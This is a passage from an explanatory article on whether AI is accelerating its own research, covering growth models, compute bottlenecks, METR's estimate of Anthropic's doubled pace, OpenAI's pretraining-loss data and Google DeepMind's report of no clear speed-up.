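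Estimates for software lie between these. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, also a research group, used a best guess of 1.2 for AI software and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for anything from a marked slowdown to a rapid acceleration. Even with a ratio of 1.2, the acceleration can be mild. If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the fifth still takes 9 months.

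Historical estimates also mix several sources of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined each year's published design with each year's public text collection. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for large models, AI has to improve the data as well as the designs to sustain this rate of progress.

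Some improvements to AI software work well only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and 4 times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Some of the progress that companies credit to better software may therefore have depended on adding chips, and that progress would shrink if AI improved the software while the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson thinks the reduction would be small, because companies probably measure their software's efficiency every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

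### Experiments need computation

The main objection to a software-only loop is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Let $L$ be the amount of research labor, human or AI, and $C$ the amount of computation for experiments. If they can't replace each other well, effort might be

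$$E = \frac{2LC}{L+C}.$$

Starting from $L=C=1$, ten times as much labor raises effort to 1.8, and unlimited labor raises it only to 2. Growth must then slow eventually, whatever the ratio of the exponents. If labor substitutes better for chips, for example because careful researchers choose more informative experiments, effort might instead be $\sqrt{LC}$, and a hundred times as much labor would give ten times the effort. With a fixed number of chips, growth would then accelerate if $a/b$ were above 2, instead of above 1.

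Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labor and computation can replace each other in AI research. One version of their model implied that they replace each other fairly easily. Another, which allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, implied that they don't. The data were not enough to show which version is right.

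In practice, companies keep adding chips, so computation for experiments isn't fixed. Capability can therefore keep growing even if labor is a poor substitute for computation, but the supply of chips would then limit how fast it grows.

### Delays, losses and a finite runway

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a more detailed model of the loop. It measures capability, $x$, by how cheaply a system can complete a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale. Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on one number:

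$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, review and integration into the next model, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if $R$ is below 1. With no losses and a constant $\sigma$, $R$ is the ratio $a/b$ from the growth model.

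Losses can therefore decide whether $R$ stays above 1. If $a/\sigma$ is 1.2 and a quarter of the gain is lost, $R$ falls to 0.9. Such losses are common in software. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, according to a summary in its *Notes*.

Delays limit the speed of amplification. An improvement helps further research only once it is part of a working successor, which takes some time $\tau$. However much computation and staff a company adds, an early advantage can't grow faster than the rate

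$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}.$$

If $R$ is 1.2 and a new model takes six months, the advantage takes at least 23 months to double. To double it sooner, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise $R$.

Amplification can also end by itself. Suppose that the current approach to AI research can't take capability beyond some level $X$, and that progress gets harder as that level approaches:

$$\sigma = \frac{\beta}{X-x}.$$

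With $X=1$, $\beta=2$ and a realized gain $\chi a$ of 4, $R$ falls from 2 at the start to 1 when $x$ is 0.5 and 0.4 when $x$ is 0.8. The loop therefore amplifies itself only in the first half of the range. A scientific breakthrough could raise $X$, so this limit applies to one approach and not necessarily to AI as a whole.

Several companies can amplify each other's progress even if none could do so alone. If each of two companies has an $R$ of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements spreading from the other add 0.4, the combined $R$ is 1.1.

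Burtsev's model implies that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. More chips and staff can speed up progress while $R$ stays below 1. A loop whose $R$ has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary growth. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to measure the gain and the rising difficulty over successive development cycles.

### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

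METR, a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3.

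METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, though computation was growing in both periods and presumably contributed to progress in both. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. If the old pace is 1 and the new one 1.9, the added use of AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. The added use of AI would then account for a little under 40% of current progress, and staff, chips, data and whatever help AI was already giving would account for the rest.

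Other measures of AI's contribution are harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research and development would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. For it to go twice as fast, much of the speedup would have to come from AI's help with work that people still led. This fits what employees told METR about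 AI speeding up research mainly as an assistant.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. METR acknowledges, in a text reposted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that one factor could be a one-time gain from reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so their acceleration could be the same gain arriving later.

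Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some evidence that reasoning models are important. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability at around the time these models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which uses a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task.

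A single jump in the rate of progress is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a steeper trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, with no change in trend afterward, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models that METR included are counted. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which fit the data quite well. So the trend probably did become steeper, though perhaps by less than the headline figure.

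Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including evidence about possible bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

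### OpenAI's models predict text better, faster

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* revealed how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. The measure is the average loss over $N$ tokens (short pieces of text), where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

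$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%, and a recent model reached about 0.76, or 47%. OpenAI reports that this recent model was the one that began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

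AI seems to have contributed less to OpenAI's acceleration than to Anthropic's. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and "only in a smaller part to automation", although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The company gives no percentages and doesn't separate the effect of research staff from that of computation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information supports this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining, applied its accumulated ideas and then used its existing computing capacity.

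The slow decline before 2026 also makes the change look larger. During those years, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't affect this loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point for Anthropic, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan compared:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
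|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but the second-lowest score.

The mismatch also appears in recent data, where the loss broke its trend in 2026 but two broad indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that capability is rising seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis for the mismatch, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

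The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The change wouldn't explain the steep fall since February, because it came two years earlier.

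Loss, like a score capped at 100%, is a poor guide to whether progress has a limit. It can't fall below zero, and even a perfect model would have some loss, since no one can predict every token of a program exactly. The present rate of decline can't last, because a loss of 0.76 falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero in less than five years. OpenAI expects that near the unknown minimum, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If so, capability could keep rising as the loss levels off.

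### Google DeepMind found no clear speed-up

AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computation and organizational investment.

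In an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, a looser sense than Sunehag's criterion that each successor must make further improvement easier. The remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI may do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same if the work is also getting harder. In the growth model, this happens when $a$ equals $b$. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figures, so progress may also have sped up since October.

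### Compounding or slowing returns?

People who expect the gains to compound can point to how quickly AI research effort could grow. The research effort behind better chips grew by only about 7% a year because companies had to find and train people. A company can run many more copies of an AI model as soon as it has the chips, and every copy improves when the model does. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

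The acceleration has also exceeded expectations. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. OpenAI sees a precedent in mathematics, where its models quickly went from producing few notable results to producing many. It considers a similarly rapid increase in pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. Such advances would strengthen the loop directly, because better pretraining would make the models better researchers.

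Those who expect slowing returns can reply that the measurements are weighted toward tasks that a computer can check, where progress may be faster than on the open-ended parts of research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. Between June and October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Because of this gap between benchmarks and real work, much of AI's potential contribution may not reach the next model, which would lower $\chi$.

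Direct comparisons of cost also favored people until recently. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in July 2026 METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By a rough estimate, human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The two best AI models gained about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000, while people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. AI was the better value only for budgets up to $3,300. The AI models started from a version that people had already optimized heavily, and stronger models have since replaced them. AIDE² is a smaller example of the difficulty of outdoing human work with AI, since its evolved agent was no better at self-improvement than a human-built one.

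The measured acceleration fits both views. Suppose that AI quadrupled research effort when it became a useful assistant, and that $a$ is 0.5. The speed of progress would immediately double, whatever the value of $b$. If effort then stopped rising and $b$ were 1, the speed would return to its old level after capability had doubled once. If $b$ were 0.25, this would take four doublings. A year of data from one company, with most of the details redacted, is not enough to distinguish these cases from a loop in which effort keeps rising.

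If the pace doubled again without faster growth in chips or staff, the change would be much harder to explain as a one-time benefit. It would be good evidence that $R$ is above 1 at Anthropic's present level of capability. But in Burtsev's model with a finite frontier, progress never passes $X$, even though $R$ can be well above 1 for half of the range.
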